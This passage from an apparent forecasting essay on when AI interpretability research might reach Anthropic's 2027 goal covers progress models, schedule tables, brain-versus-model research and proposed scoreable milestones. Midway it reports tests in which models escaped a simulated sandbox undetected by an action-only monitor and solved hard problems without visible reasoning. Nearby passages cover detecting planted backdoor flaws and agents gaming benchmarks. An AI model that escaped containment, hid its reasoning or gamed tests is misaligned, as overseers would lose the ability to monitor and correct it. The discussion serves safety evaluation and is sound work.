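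Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, got a similar result for AI research in general. They gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Together the two studies make it hard to defend an f close to 1 today, although a proposal that nobody published may still be good.

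The next table shows when the work would finish for different values of f and s, starting from the same 2.6 years.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | April 2029 | January 2029 |
| 50% | November 2028 | May 2028 |
| 90% | May 2028 | June 2027 |

If AI helps with nine-tenths of the work, making that part ten times faster rather than twice as fast saves almost another year, but if AI helps with only a fifth, the size of the speedup hardly matters.

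#### If automated researchers arrive

The share could rise quickly if OpenAI builds an automated AI researcher by March 2028, as planned. OpenAI has a short but good record with such dates, since it reported meeting its goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. Altman called both dates "plausible" in October 2025, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

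If AI doubled the speed of half the work until the end of March 2028, and a new system then sped up 90% of the work tenfold, interpretability would reach its goal in May 2028 instead of November. The gain is only about six months because most of the work would be finished before the new system arrived.

OpenAI's date could also slip, and extending its schedule by NASA's 57% would move the date to the summer of 2029, too late to help. But AI performance has often improved sooner than forecast, so an overrun based on spacecraft may be the wrong correction for this date. Growth in AI's abilities has surprised even specialists who measure them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

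### Brains and AI models as objects of study

Three of the ten programmes studied brains, and AI models are much easier to study. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that researchers have a level of access to models "that is simply not possible in biological systems". Researchers can copy a model exactly, record all its internal activity, change one part and run the same input again. The MICrONS team needed months just to photograph its piece of mouse brain, whereas an interpretability researcher gets a model's complete wiring in a file.

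Easier access removes some of the reasons the brain projects were late. Markram blamed his delays mostly on neuroscientists who were slow to share measurements, a problem that can't delay a company studying its own models. Without the three brain programmes, the success rate rises to 3 of 7, and the formula gives 44% instead of 33%.

Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems suggests that the remaining difficulties have more to do with theory than with data. They divide reverse-engineering into three steps:

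1. Break the network into parts.
2. Work out what each part does.
3. Test whether that description is right.

Researchers still have trouble with the first step, which is finding the right parts to divide a model into. Individual neurons are the obvious choice, but they aren't the right parts because, like neurons in brains, they often respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues write that the existing methods for finding better parts lack solid theoretical foundations. Neuroscientists who tried to simulate a brain had a similar problem, since they didn't know how much detail a simulated neuron needed.

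Even a small model can solve a problem in a way nobody expected. Researchers trained one to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding the numbers and subtracting 12 if necessary, as a person would. Researchers understood this only afterwards, although they had access to every number in the model from the start.

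The list dates from January 2025, three months before Amodei's essay, and researchers at Anthropic helped write it. It concludes that the field had "considerable distance to cover" before making satisfactory progress towards most of its goals. Researchers have made some progress since, but Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering later in 2025.

#### A moving target

Brains are easier to study than AI models in one respect. A mouse brain in 2026 works the same way as one in 2016, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and findings about an old model may not apply to its successor.

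Recent tests show how quickly the relevant properties can change. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to check on them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the earlier models AISI had tested was about six minutes.

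According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), better base models and some architectural changes improve this unwritten reasoning. Developers will keep making such changes because they also make models more capable. Interpretability researchers will then have to explain longer chains of hidden computation than they did when Amodei set his goal.

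Watching what a model does may not be an adequate substitute. AISI also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures leave out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. Even so, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

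To include this in the forecast, suppose each new generation of models makes part of the earlier interpretability work useless:

adjusted time = time left ÷ (1 − share of progress lost)

If researchers lose a fifth of their progress this way, 1.95 years becomes about 2.4 and the date moves from November 2028 to May 2029, which cancels most of the benefit of AI assistance. If they lose half, the date becomes October 2030. Nobody has measured this share. It could be large, since most TrojAI detectors did much worse on models from other rounds, but researchers would lose very little with a method that carries over easily to new models.

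### Which assumptions move the date most

The next table starts from the November 2028 date and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | New date | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Goal due at the start of 2027, not the end | September 2027 | 14 months earlier |
| Overrun of 40%, not 57% | July 2028 | 4 months earlier |
| Overrun of 100%, not 57% | September 2029 | 10 months later |
| AI speeds up 20% of the work, not 50% | April 2029 | 5 months later |
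| AI speeds up 90% of the work, not 50% | May 2028 | 6 months earlier |
| Assisted work goes ten times as fast, not twice | May 2028 | 6 months earlier |
| New models undo half of the progress | October 2030 | 23 months later |
| Anthropic replaces or drops the goal | No date | Not measurable |

The last row matters most because, on the 33% estimate, its outcome or a similar one happens about two times in three. Among the rows with dates, the result depends most on how well interpretability methods carry over to a new model, and next on which of two readings of "by 2027" is used. The choice between NASA's overruns and SpaceX's changes the result least, although it looks like the most scientific part of the calculation.

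The assumptions about AI have a larger effect when changed together. If AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, the date moves to June 2027, 17 months earlier than with the original values. If the goal's deadline is the end of 2027, this is the only case in these tables that meets it.

For the same reason, quoting November 2028 as a prediction would be a mistake. On these numbers, Anthropic has about a one in three chance of meeting the goal as stated. If it does, the date could reasonably be anywhere from 2027 to the early 2030s.

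### Milestones that could be scored

Much of this uncertainty comes from the wording of the goal, and Anthropic could remove that part without any new science. Sharkey and colleagues provide a useful starting point. They say researchers understand a model's decisions if they can use its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. The goals they list are monitoring models for signs of dangerous thinking, modifying them, predicting what they will do and extracting what they know. Each of these can become a quantitative test.

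The pass marks below are invented, and experts would need to argue about them.

| Milestone | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|
| Find planted flaws, including kinds the toolmakers have never seen | 80% found, at most 5% false alarms, and 15 percentage points more found than by a team that can't look inside the models |
| Predict behaviour in new situations from a description of the mechanism | More accurate than forecasters who see only the model's past answers |
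| Remove a harmful behaviour | Fidelity, the measure TrojAI used, of at least 0.9 |
| Extract a secret that a model has learned to keep | Correct in eight of ten models |
| Repeat the flaw test on the next model | Detection rate falls by less than 5 points, within 30 days of getting the model |

The last row tests the assumption that had the largest effect on the date.

Such tests need many models. If investigators find 16 of 20 planted flaws, the true detection rate could be from about 56% to 94%. To have a good chance of distinguishing a team that finds 80% of flaws from one that finds 65%, testers would need roughly 140 flawed models for each team, or fewer if both teams examined the same ones. TrojAI's language-model round in April 2024 had 12 test models in total. A schedule for a milestone like this also has to include building the test.

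A numerical score would probably speed up the research too. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), a LessWrong post by frmsaul, argues that people can hand safety tasks to AI when the results are easy to check, and gives the example of auditing games, in which investigators look for a hidden flaw. A good test therefore raises f in the formula. If scoreable milestones let AI do 80% of the work ten times faster, the 2.6 years would shrink to about nine months and end in August 2027.

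AI researchers might get very good at the test without getting much better at finding real problems. Chen and colleagues saw a version of this when their agents optimised a single benchmark and the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Using several benchmarks and keeping one hidden worked much better. frmsaul notes that people still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and that it is hard to measure whether a technique will keep working on smarter models.

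Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the ones that arise naturally. A developer could check this by publishing a list of the problems that interpretability found before a model's release, then counting a year later how many problems were known in total:

share caught = problems found before release ÷ all problems known a year later

If interpretability had found 12 problems and users and researchers found eight more during the year, the share would be 60%. The true share would probably be lower, because some problems would still be undiscovered. But this estimate would be close to measuring what Amodei promised, and a developer could start keeping the list with its next model.
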